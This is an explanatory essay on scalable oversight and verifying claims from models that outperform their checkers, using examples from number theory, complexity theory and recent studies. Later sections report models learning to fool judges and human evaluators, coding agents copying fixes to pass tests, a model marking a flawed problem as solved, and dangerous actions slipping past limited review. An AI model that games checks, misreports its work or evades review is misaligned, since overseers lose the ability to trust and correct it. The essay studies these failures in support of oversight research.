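# Checking claims from AI models that know more than their overseers

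## What it takes for someone to check a claim

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. Much of that supervision consists of a checker deciding whether to accept a model's answer, such as a diagnosis, a proof, or an assurance that a program is safe to run. The checker may be a person or a weaker model that people already have reason to trust.

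A checker who knows more than the model can compare its answer with their own, as a teacher does when marking homework. Once the model knows more, the checker has to tell right answers from wrong ones without being able to produce the right ones. That isn't always possible, but mathematicians have been doing it for a long time, and an episode from 1903 shows how.

### Cole's factors

On October 31, 1903, Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University addressed the American Mathematical Society on the number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. In 1644 Marin Mersenne had put this number on a list of primes, numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves. Nobody can tell by looking at the digits whether it is prime or composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole said nothing during his talk. He worked out 2^67 − 1 on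 the board, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number, which showed that it is composite.

Anyone in the room could follow the multiplication, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and a good deal of adding up. Finding the factors was much harder. In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, Cole (1903) describes searching the first sixteen million whole numbers for a factor and finding none. He then looked for two squares, a² and b², that differ by 2^67 − 1, because a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), so a suitable pair gives the factors. Conditions on remainders narrowed the possible values of a to numbers spaced 1,323,536,760 apart, and further tests led him to a = 381,015,982,504. According to the MAA, Cole told E. T. Bell in 1911 that the factorization had taken him "three years of Sundays."

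The two factors are a certificate, which is extra material that comes with a claim and makes it easy to check. Someone who can multiply could use them to check the claim at a blackboard within an hour or so, but couldn't check it there without them.

Someone without Cole's factors had another way to check that 2^67 − 1 is composite. Édouard Lucas had already announced that his calculations pointed to this, though Cole notes that Lucas's method does not supply the factors. The modern form of the method starts with the number 4. The checker squares it, subtracts 2, and keeps only the remainder after division by 2^67 − 1, then repeats these steps on each new remainder, for 65 rounds in total. If the final remainder is zero, 2^67 − 1 is prime; otherwise it is composite. This check takes a few weeks of arithmetic, and the checker has to know the procedure and trust the theorem behind it.

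### Verifiable by whom, and with what

So the question of whether a claim "can be checked" has no answer until someone fills in the rest. A claim is verifiable relative to a checker, a checking budget and a method. The budget is the time, money and number of questions that the checker may spend on that one claim. If the checker, using the method within the budget, can neither confirm nor refute the claim, it is an unresolved claim for that combination, which leaves entirely open whether it is true. The single claim that 2^67 − 1 is composite comes out differently from row to row:

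| Checker | Method | Budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Looking at the digits | A minute | Unresolved |
| Someone who can multiply | Multiplying Cole's two factors | An hour or so | Confirmed |
| Someone who knows Lucas's test | 65 rounds of squaring and dividing | A few weeks by hand | Confirmed |
| Someone who knows what form the factors must take | Trying candidates one by one | One year by hand | Unresolved |
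| The same person | The same | About 14 years by hand | Confirmed |

The last figure is rough. Cole shows that every factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608, so the smaller factor is about the 240,000th candidate. Reaching it would take nearly fourteen years at ten minutes a division and eight hours a day.

Better methods can make it possible to check claims that were once out of reach. The mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that in 1970 it was barely possible to factor a "hard" 20-digit number, but numbers of 50 digits were becoming routine by 1980. In 1994 his algorithm factored a 129-digit number that a *Scientific American* column had said would be safe for 40 quadrillion years. That error is a reason to be cautious about flat statements that something is uncheckable. But a checker whose abilities stay fixed will leave more claims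 unresolved as models learn more.

### Accepting what is true, rejecting what is false

A method for checking claims should be both complete and sound. Completeness means that the checker accepts a true claim when someone defends it honestly, and soundness means that the checker rejects a false claim however anyone defends it. Computer scientists developed these standards in the 1980s for interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an honest verifier with limited power. Either standard is easy to meet alone, since a checker can achieve completeness by accepting every claim or soundness by rejecting every claim.

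Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "however anyone defends it", as an old schoolroom test for multiplication shows. You add up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains. Cole's two factors both reduce to 1, so their product should too. The digits of 2^67 − 1 do reduce to 1, so the multiplication passes. Every correct multiplication passes this test, a property called completeness. A wrong answer with random errors passes about one time in nine. This false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, may be tolerable for catching accidental errors.

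Someone who wants to cheat can exploit the digit-sum test. Swapping two digits leaves the digit sum unchanged, so the wrong answer 193,707,721 × 761,838,275,287 also passes. A cheat who knows the test can submit only wrong answers that pass, which raises the false acceptance rate from one in nine for accidental errors to 100%. A false acceptance rate therefore depends on which wrong answers are tested, and a low rate on honest mistakes is little evidence that the test is sound.

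A checker can do much better by choosing the test at random after seeing the answer. Say the checker randomly picks one of the 1,061 four-digit primes, divides all three numbers by it, and compares the remainders. If the multiplication is wrong, the test misses the error only when the prime divides the difference between the true product and 2^67 − 1. That difference has at most 21 digits, and the product of any seven different four-digit primes is larger, so at most six of the 1,061 primes can miss the error. The cheat's chance of passing is below 0.6 percent whatever numbers they choose, and with two independent picks it falls to about 1 in 31,000.

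Questions can sometimes replace a certificate. Suppose a checker cannot taste the difference between two wines, but a companion says they differ. The checker repeatedly pours one at random and asks which it is, keeping the pouring secret so that the companion has to rely on taste. If the wines differ, the companion can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the companion is guessing, and the chance of twenty correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. A long run of correct answers therefore gives the checker good grounds to believe that the wines differ, which they could never have learned by tasting.

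Repetition works here because each round is independent of the others. It works poorly for people checking arguments. A reader who misses a flaw because they don't know enough statistics will probably miss it again on a second reading, and ten readers with the same training may all miss it.

### Why a checker fails

Three different things can leave a claim unresolved, and they call for different cures.

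The checker may lack the knowledge needed to check a claim. In the autumn of 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, settling a question that had stumped number theorists for decades. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the original proof was eight pages long, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green shortened it to five, which an expert can check in a few hours. Someone who has never studied the subject could not check it even in a few hundred hours. They would need an education in the subject, an expert to rely on, or a proof that a computer can check.

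A checker may also have enough knowledge but not enough time. Each step in the search for Cole's factors is ordinary division, but there are too many steps. Certificates, dividing the work, and checking a random sample of it can all help with this problem.

The third problem is that people may have no agreed standard of correctness. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the example of checking whether a pile of sand is more than six inches tall. If the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, the checker needs very precise instruments, and also has to decide what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains, which more precision can't settle. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, likewise lists "objective truth", meaning that everyone agrees what a good solution is, as a condition separate from being fast to verify. One of his examples is a new diet of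 bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test for whether it is beneficial to a general population. Enough funding makes a trial that long possible, but if one doctor takes "beneficial" to mean a longer life and another takes it to mean lower weight, they can still disagree about the diet after the trial ends.

The right remedy depends on which of these is the problem. For example, giving more time to a checker who lacks the necessary concepts mostly makes them more confident rather than more accurate.

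### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for overseeing strong models rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than coming up with one. This is true of Cole's factors and of sudoku puzzles, one of Wei's examples. Wei adds that it is not always true. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

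Wei also points out that preparation can make an answer easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does nearly the same for a program. But somebody has to write the key, so none exists for questions that no person can yet answer.

The saying is related to an open problem in the theory of computation, which is whether the classes P and NP are the same. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. "Does this sudoku grid have a solution?" is in NP because the filled-in grid serves as the certificate. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes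 differ, in which case some questions have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the problem as unsolved on November 28, 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported talk of unpublished AI discoveries and warned that a solution would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. A solution would do so only if it showed that P equals NP and somebody had a practical algorithm. The Landau–Siegel proof also prompted speculation, and 凤凰网 quotes the Stanford number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman as saying that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests that P and NP differ. The proof is five pages long and took decades to find, which illustrates the intuition that finding a proof can be much harder than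 checking it. But it is weak evidence that P and NP differ, because it concerns one theorem, while the P versus NP problem is about how the work of searching grows over an infinite family of questions.

NP also requires a certificate only for "yes" answers. A filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for large puzzles with no solution.

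John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from this. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he argues that the theory only supports the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is that writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but provably no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

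Christiano replied that the intuition comes more from everyday life than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. A checker who cannot tell whether the program halts can reject it and ask for one where the answer is obvious, just as one can ask for a taller pile of sand.

Wentworth's answer was that this works only if nobody is trying to fool the checker. An adversary looks for exactly those cases that seem obvious and are not. He also thinks that the everyday examples flatter us, since reviewers do not have to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. (Christiano's rejoinder was that under the same rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either.)

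Christiano granted that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a hole anywhere and the defender has to search all of the code. But he argued that a hole is usually quick to confirm once someone points it out, and that other AI systems could point it out. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after it has been explained. Wentworth replied that we would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano thought we could still look for them in fields like software, where an actual attack settles whether a flaw is real, for instance by collecting flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. He had looked at some results from a contest for deceptively written code and found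 that laypeople could easily recognize the tricks once they were explained.

Both men seem to be right about different claims. "There is a hole on this line" has a natural certificate, but "There is no hole anywhere" is a claim about every possible input, as is a model's report that its work is safe. Christiano's reply turns this second kind of claim into a search for counterexamples, which is the idea behind debate, where two models argue before a weaker judge. But a search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the searcher was able and willing to find a counterexample. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Such training rewards passing the check, so if the check has a gap, training can push a model to exploit it without any intent to deceive.

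Checking an answer never takes much more work than solving the problem, because a checker can ignore any evidence supplied with the answer, run a procedure that solves the problem, and compare results. This doesn't help a checker who can't run the procedure, such as a person overseeing a stronger model.

### Knowing what the model knows

Suppose a model multiplies two enormous primes, then gives a checker the product and claims that it has exactly two prime factors. This takes the model a moment, but checking the claim means factoring the number, which may be hopeless even for a checker with more skill and a faster computer. If the model also hands over the two primes, checking is easy, because computers can quickly test whether a number is prime. The checker was at a disadvantage only because the model knew the primes from having done the work.

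Christiano calls the general problem informed oversight. The overseer has to be able to work out everything the model knows about how good its proposed action is. Being smarter than the model is not enough. If a model copies a story from an obscure book, a smarter overseer who has not read the book will praise the story's originality. A short encyclopedia-style entry titled *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer look at the model's thought processes as well as its output, but notes that the overseer must then understand something of how the model's mind works.

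How would anyone know that an overseer misses nothing? Christiano proposed a condition, as part of a preliminary definition of a property he named universality:

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

The symbols are less forbidding than they look.

- E stands for our own expectations, "we" being whoever must decide whether to rely on the overseer. E[X] is our best estimate of X.
- E1 stands for the overseer's expectations, and E1[X] for its estimate of X.
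- E2 stands for the expectations that we can attribute to the model under oversight.
- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. It could be 1 if a program is secure and 0 if it is not, so that an estimate of X is a probability.
- Φ(E1, E2) is some piece of information about what the overseer and the model believe. Christiano requires it to be simple to define and, roughly, to be something that one could confirm from finitely many of their estimates without needing perfect precision.
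- The vertical bar means "given that".

Whatever we learn about both parties' beliefs, our best estimate of X should equal the estimate we then expect the overseer to have. This has to hold for every X and every permitted Φ.

Suppose the model wrote a program, and we learn that the overseer puts the probability that it is secure at about 0.9, while the model, judging by its inner workings, puts it at about 0.2. The condition holds only if our own probability, given both numbers, is about 0.9. Most people would go well below that, because the model may know about a hole in the program that the overseer missed. To stay at 0.9, we must be confident that the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the model to 0.2 and has good reason to say 0.9 anyway.

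An overseer that met this standard could safely reward a model. Suppose the overseer scores each action by how good it expects the action to be, and the model always takes the action with the highest score. The model then prefers one action to another only when the overseer expects it to turn out better, and the standard guarantees that we expect the same. This assumes that the model keeps behaving as it did in training, which is a separate concern.

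The equation defines "better informed" by whom we would trust. Christiano considered requiring instead that the overseer's estimate be closer to the truth on every question, but rejected this because nobody could meet it. Even true information makes some estimates worse. A doctor who learns that a patient smokes will rightly raise the estimated risk of lung cancer, but many smokers never get the disease, and for them the new estimate is less accurate. Because the definition is subjective, the equation describes our trust but cannot guarantee that the overseer deserves it. If a bad argument would persuade both us and the overseer, the equation can hold while everyone is wrong. It can also hold for one person and fail for another. In Christiano's example, a debate with Alice as judge cannot satisfy him unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

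E2 is the main reason the condition is hard to meet. A model's beliefs include more than what it says when asked. Christiano wants the overseer to match any belief that we could reasonably attribute to the model, including beliefs we might infer from its behavior, as when a chess program's moves show which positions it rates highly. He concedes that "reasonably" is the most informal part of the definition. Some model will always have more elaborate beliefs than any fixed overseer, so the overseer must become more powerful as the model does, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than it.

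How hard it is to check a claim depends on how the model reaches its answers. If the model reasons in steps from general principles, the overseer can follow the steps and test the principles against the same data that the model learned from. If it simulates a room atom by atom, the simulation may determine whether the people in the room are happy without containing the word "happy", so the overseer needs a way to translate facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano was most troubled by the case where training selects a method simply because it predicts well, and nobody can explain why it works. The overseer then has only the method's record of success to work out what its internal quantities refer to and whether to believe them. He was tentatively hopeful that careful statistical reasoning could do this, but he thought that none of the candidate systems he listed, including debate,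 would plausibly meet the standard without some further mechanism.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that an overseer could learn everything a model knows and still miss that its outputs are harmful. His example is a giant table that lists, for every input, the output that a model scheming against its overseer would give. The table does no reasoning, so the overseer may find no beliefs to attribute to it, but its outputs are as harmful as the scheming model's. A training process could produce something similar by compressing one system into another. The overseer would therefore have to uncover the knowledge used throughout the training process, as well as what the finished model knows.

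## Finding which claims a given checker cannot settle

Researchers can use a sample of a model's claims to measure how often a particular checker cannot settle a claim and how often it is misled. They need a sample because nobody can list everything that the model knows and its overseer does not.

1. Draw claims at random from the work that the model will actually do. A benchmark is a poor substitute, because it covers only what somebody thought to ask.
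2. Give each claim to the checker, with the same budget and method that the checker will have in practice. The checker marks it confirmed, refuted or unresolved.
3. For some of the claims, obtain the ground truth, which is the right answer as fixed by something independent of the checker. It may come from an experiment, from program tests that the checker has not seen, or from experts with much more time (though experts sometimes disagree).
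4. Use those claims to estimate the false acceptance rate.

A checker who falls for a bad argument marks the claim confirmed, so step 3 has to include claims that the checker felt sure about. If experts examine a larger share of some groups than others, their results also have to be scaled up to each group's full size. Suppose a checker confirms 800 claims out of 1,000, refutes 50 and leaves 150 unresolved. Experts examine 100 of the confirmed claims and find 5 wrong, all 50 of the refuted claims and find 45 wrong, and 50 of the unresolved claims and find 20 wrong. Pooling these 200 claims would give a false acceptance rate of 7 percent, because the checker confirmed 5 of the 70 wrong claims. That is too low, since the experts examined only one in eight of the confirmed claims but all of the refuted ones. Scaling up gives 40 wrong claims among the confirmed and 145 overall, so the rate is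 about 28 percent. If people also use the unresolved claims, it is 69 percent.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) sorted claims on a large scale by whether a checker could settle them. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. The model started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and went on to subjects linked in its earlier articles, moving from famous subjects to obscure ones. The researchers audited 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. They had a second model, GPT-4.1-nano, compare each claim with evidence they had retrieved using only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence the evidence.

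The longer companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026), sets out the rule for the verdicts. If a source gives a school's founding year as 1850, it refutes the claim that the school dates from 1920. If the source mentions only that the school is in Paris, the claim is unresolved. These are the results with Wikipedia as the evidence:

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Confirmed | Refuted | Unresolved |
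|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The 94 percent figure comes from only ten articles, but the decline from two links to six is just as clear. The percentages also leave out subjects that have no Wikipedia article. Nearly half the subjects at six links have no article, and counting their claims as unresolved would lower the confirmed share there to about 29 percent.

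The unresolved claims could be true or false, so at six links, anywhere from 56 to 99 percent of the claims about subjects with an article could be true. Evidence too thin to confirm a true claim is usually too thin to contradict a false one, so the low refuted rate does not justify Saeed and Razniewski's inference that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the unresolved claims could be either real knowledge or plausible invention.

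A better method can settle some of the claims that a checker leaves open. Wikipedia confirmed four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, an academic society, and left six open. A selected set of other websites confirmed five of those six.

To test the judge, one person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the confirmations, 27 of the refutations and 31 of the unresolved verdicts. The reviewer saw the same evidence as the judge, so the review tested how well the judge reads sources, not whether the sources are right.

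### What false acceptance does to accepted work

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, and its checker accepts 95 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A later model is right 90 percent of the time, but 80 percent of its wrong answers get past the same checker. For every 1,000 answers:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers accepted | 570 | 855 |
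| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 80 |
| Errors before checking | 40% | 10% |
| Errors in accepted work | 17% | 8.6% |

Accepted work has improved, almost entirely because the model has improved. Checking used to remove more than half of the errors from accepted work, but now it lowers the error rate only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent.

The odds that an accepted answer is wrong equal the odds before checking times the ratio of the false acceptance rate to the share of right answers that the checker accepts. That ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, for the earlier model and 0.84 for the later one. If it reaches 1, the checker's acceptance gives no evidence that an answer is right.

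The checker does even worse on the answers it rejects. Of the 65 answers it rejects from the later model, 45 are right. Overall, it judges 87.5 percent of the later model's answers correctly, which is below the deference baseline of 90 percent that it would get by accepting every answer. On the earlier model's answers, the same checker scored 85 percent against a baseline of 60 percent.

The false acceptance rate can rise like this without a worse checker or any deceptive behavior by the model, because mistakes that are easy to spot are often also easy to train away. The earlier model made 280 errors that the checker could catch and 120 that it could not. If the later model no longer makes 260 of the catchable errors and 40 of the others, 100 errors remain. The checker can't catch 80 of those, so the false acceptance rate is 80 percent.

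Rare errors are also harder to study. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the later model contains about 100 wrong ones, enough to estimate the checker's false acceptance rate to within about 8 percentage points. If a model errs only once in a thousand answers, the same precision requires knowing whether each of about 100,000 answers is correct.

### Estimating errors without ground truth

Because ground truth is hard to obtain, people often look for substitutes, such as the model's own confidence, agreement among repeated answers, or another model's assessment. *The Verification Tax* (Jason Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what these substitutes can do. The theorem concerns calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that gives 90 percent confidence for each answer and is right 90 percent of the time has a calibration error of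 zero.

The proof compares two worlds in which a model is completely sure of every answer. In one world all of its answers are right, so its calibration error is 0, and in the other all of them are wrong, so the error is 1. The questions, answers and stated confidence are the same in both worlds. An estimate that uses no ground truth must therefore also be the same in both, so it will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them, regardless of how many questions or how much computing power it uses.

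The theorem assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes by at most L for each unit of confidence. The guaranteed error is half of L or one half, whichever is smaller, but this is a worst-case result, so a label-free estimate may still be close in practice. The proof also lets the truth vary freely while the questions and answers stay fixed. That fairly describes a checker who has no independent way to settle the claims, but a judge who can add knows that 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong without a label. Wang's extension of the result to model judges of any capability is therefore too strong. For claims that the judge cannot settle, though, its opinion provides no guarantee about the model's calibration.

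Ground truth helps an auditor estimate a model's calibration, but the estimate improves slowly as labels are added. If the model errs at a rate ε and the auditor has ground truth for m randomly chosen answers, the smallest achievable error in the estimate is roughly proportional to the cube root of ε/m, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. Wang estimates that on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions, differences below about 0.028 in calibration or 0.006 in accuracy are noise. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test does better, with an error proportional to the square root of ε/m. Either way, detecting miscalibration as large as the error rate takes on the order of 1/ε labels, or about 10,000 for a model that errs once in 10,000 answers.

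### Judges beyond their own ability

A judge that knows the subject can supply some of the missing ground truth, so the limits of its knowledge matter. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines solutions to difficult science problems that reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and trying it on a few cases. Experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions without knowing an automatic judge's verdicts. A panel of three strong models missed 39 percent of the solutions in which experts found a shortcut and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean ones. It missed about a quarter of the shortcuts in mathematics but more than half in chemistry.

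Ren and colleagues conclude that judges miss shortcuts on problems they can't solve themselves, because spotting a shortcut often means redoing the work. One solution stated that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An earlier version of the judge accepted this without checking, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23 × 23 × 1,867. Replacing one member of the panel with a weaker model also lowered agreement with the experts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers arrived at their explanation by reading disagreements afterward, and each label came from a single expert.

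The judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 percent of solutions to contest problems and 37.4 percent of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. If judges miss more shortcuts as problems get harder, their statistics are least reliable on the hardest problems, and the true rise is steeper than these figures suggest.

Having the judge solve the task itself is a cheap way to look for problems in advance. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports such a test on programming tasks, with three attempts per task and a total cost of about 3 pence for a small judge and 15 pence for a frontier one. On a task about intervals, the small judge succeeded all three times and the frontier judge only once. The frontier judge later praised a bug based on a misconception it shared. Three attempts are too few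 for a reliable success rate, but the case shows why a more expensive judge still needs to be tested on the task at hand.

According to *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by the three best small judges came from accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. That share depends on how many wrong answers the test contained, so it isn't a false acceptance rate.

### Why the unresolved set grows

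If the model improves while the checker, budget and method stay the same, the model learns facts and techniques that the checker doesn't have. Every claim that rests on them joins the set of claims that the checker cannot settle, and no claims leave the set because the checker hasn't changed.

This argument is about the claims a model could make. The unresolved share of its actual work also depends on what people ask. If a tax office keeps asking the same questions, its auditors won't find the answers any harder to check because the model has learned algebraic geometry. But people tend to give stronger models harder work, and then the unresolved share grows too. Some new claims will come with a certificate, like Cole's factors, that a checker with modest skills can use, and those need not add to the unresolved set.

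Longer outputs leave more claims unsettled, even when every claim is within the checker's abilities. A reviewer who needs six minutes per claim can settle ten in an hour. If the model's report grows from ten claims to two hundred, the same hour leaves 190 unsettled.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris considers a shortage of review time more central to scalable oversight than actions too subtle for any human to understand. An AI agent that fixes bugs may submit thousands of changes. A person with enough time could work out whether any one of them is good or introduces a security hole, but reviewing them all that carefully would cost too much. The budget per action therefore determines which errors overseers can see. Shlegeris thinks that early transformative models may not be much smarter than people, and that it's implausible that one of them could get a dangerous action past a reviewer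 who could spend the whole project's budget on checking it. He finds it much easier to imagine such an action getting past a reviewer with an ordinary budget.

If reviewers have 100 hours to check 10,000 actions, they can spend 36 seconds on each, which is enough to notice a deleted file but probably not a subtle hole in a login system. They could instead spend half an hour on each of 200 randomly chosen actions. If 1 percent of all actions contain a subtle flaw, they will review about two flawed ones and learn that the problem exists. But a single disastrous action has a 98 percent chance of escaping review. An agent that waits for approval before each risky step may also get much less done.

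Rewarding a model for passing a check can increase the share of its wrong answers that pass, because training selects for the errors that the checker misses. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small language models on grade-school math problems. The judge model that gave the reward saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and it was not updated during training. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, the judges accepted between 16 and 56 percent of wrong answers before training, and between 47 and 99 percent after 100 to 150 steps.

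Accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve in any pairing. In the worst case it fell from 33 to 2 percent, while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62 to 100 percent. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about five points, so for that model the judge's reward explains the lack of progress. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward.

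One accepted solution had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three people, 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge that accepted it had almost five times as many parameters as the model it was grading, and in all but one pairing the judge was at least as large as the model. So training can find a checker's blind spots even when the checker is not the weaker of the two. Better judges were fooled less often. After the smaller model had trained against three judges from one family, the smallest judge accepted 99 percent of its wrong answers, the middle one 86 percent and the largest 47 percent. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and model determines how quickly the judge is fooled. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what that theory predicts, though twelve pairings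 are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) had earlier found a similar problem with human evaluators. Models trained on question answering and programming, with an imperfect reward in place of true correctness, learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers had fewer side effects but didn't make the answers easy to check. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. Rewarding correctness alone can therefore produce right answers that the checker cannot settle. Training with debate is one attempt to reward arguments that a judge can follow.

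### Whether assistants can keep up

All of this assumes that the checker stays the same, but a better model can also help with checking. If its help improves faster than its claims get harder to check, the set of claims the checker cannot settle can shrink.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of long passages. The study used OpenAI models much weaker than today's. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted to mislead the people checking them. They found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time working alone and 45 percent of the time when they could also see the critiques. They also raised more objections with the critiques, and about the same share were valid (71 percent with critiques, 73 percent without), so the number of invalid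 objections rose too.

Larger models' answers were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15 percent of summaries from the weakest models but in more than 30 percent from the strongest, no doubt partly because the strongest models' summaries were better. Even among summaries that people could fault, models had more trouble pointing out the flaws in those from larger models. But on this task, as models grew larger, their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster than the difficulty increased. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and putting words in alphabetical order, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it fundamental. They also did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning on both answers and critiques.

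Two things limit how far this result generalizes. The people in the experiment could have read the whole passage, so the critiques mostly saved them time, and helping someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may be much harder. The participants also missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with help.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could say what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two closes as models get larger, which suggests that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. A model could therefore have detected a flaw, in some sense, and still leave the checker unable to settle whether the answer is flawed.

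Recent models sometimes point out that a problem is flawed and still return an answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes a problem about a beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull, in which an added gauge reading contradicts the rest of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the description of the bed, then returned a solution marked as solved. Someone who looks only at the status would accept this answer and miss the objection in the full reply.

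In the earlier example, the checker accepted 80 of the later model's 100 wrong answers. To bring the false acceptance rate back down to 30 percent, an assistant would have to expose 50 of those 80 without persuading the checker to reject too many right answers. This needs to be measured again with each new model, since the new assistant may share the new model's blind spots.

Upgrading the checker during training can help a great deal. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained coding agents to repair real software and rewarded them for passing tests. Some agents took shortcuts, such as finding the original fix and copying it. The team added a monitor that penalized suspicious behavior. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspected samples of the agents' work so that the monitor could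 be updated to catch new tricks. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks passed by a detected shortcut fell from 28.57 percent to 0.56 percent, and the share passed without one rose from 40 to 61 percent.

But the same monitor decided what counted as a shortcut, so it would have counted any trick it missed as honest work. To estimate how many it missed, someone would have to independently check a random sample of the runs it cleared.

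## Asking for a proof that a computer can check

An overseer who cannot follow an argument can ask for a formal proof, written in a language that lets a computer program check every step. Mathematicians have had such programs, called proof assistants, for about fifty years, but formal proofs took so much work to write that few results had one. AI models now write formal proofs that run to millions of lines. The same program can check a student's first exercise and a proof too long for anyone to read, so harder claims don't require a more capable checker.

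### What the program checks

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) starts from a definition of proof that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom, which needs no proof, or follows from two earlier statements: if the list already contains A and "A implies B", the next statement may be B. Mathematicians don't write papers this way because the lists would be far too long, but length is much less of an obstacle for a computer.

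Lean, the most popular proof assistant, has richer rules but works on the same principle. It builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 goes like this:

1. 2 + 2 is 2 + S(1), which equals S(2 + 1) by the rule for S.
2. 2 + 1 is 2 + S(0), which equals S(2 + 0) by the same rule.
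3. 2 + 0 = 2 by the rule for 0.
4. So 2 + 2 = S(S(2)), which is 4.

Every step of a formal proof replaces one string of symbols with another according to a rule. A program can confirm that each replacement is allowed without interpreting the symbols as numbers.

A short proof can also cover infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The equation holds when n is 0, by the rule for 0. If it holds for some n, then 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n), so it holds for the next number too. By induction, another of Lean's rules, it therefore holds for every n. Testing could not establish this, because it would always leave some numbers untried.

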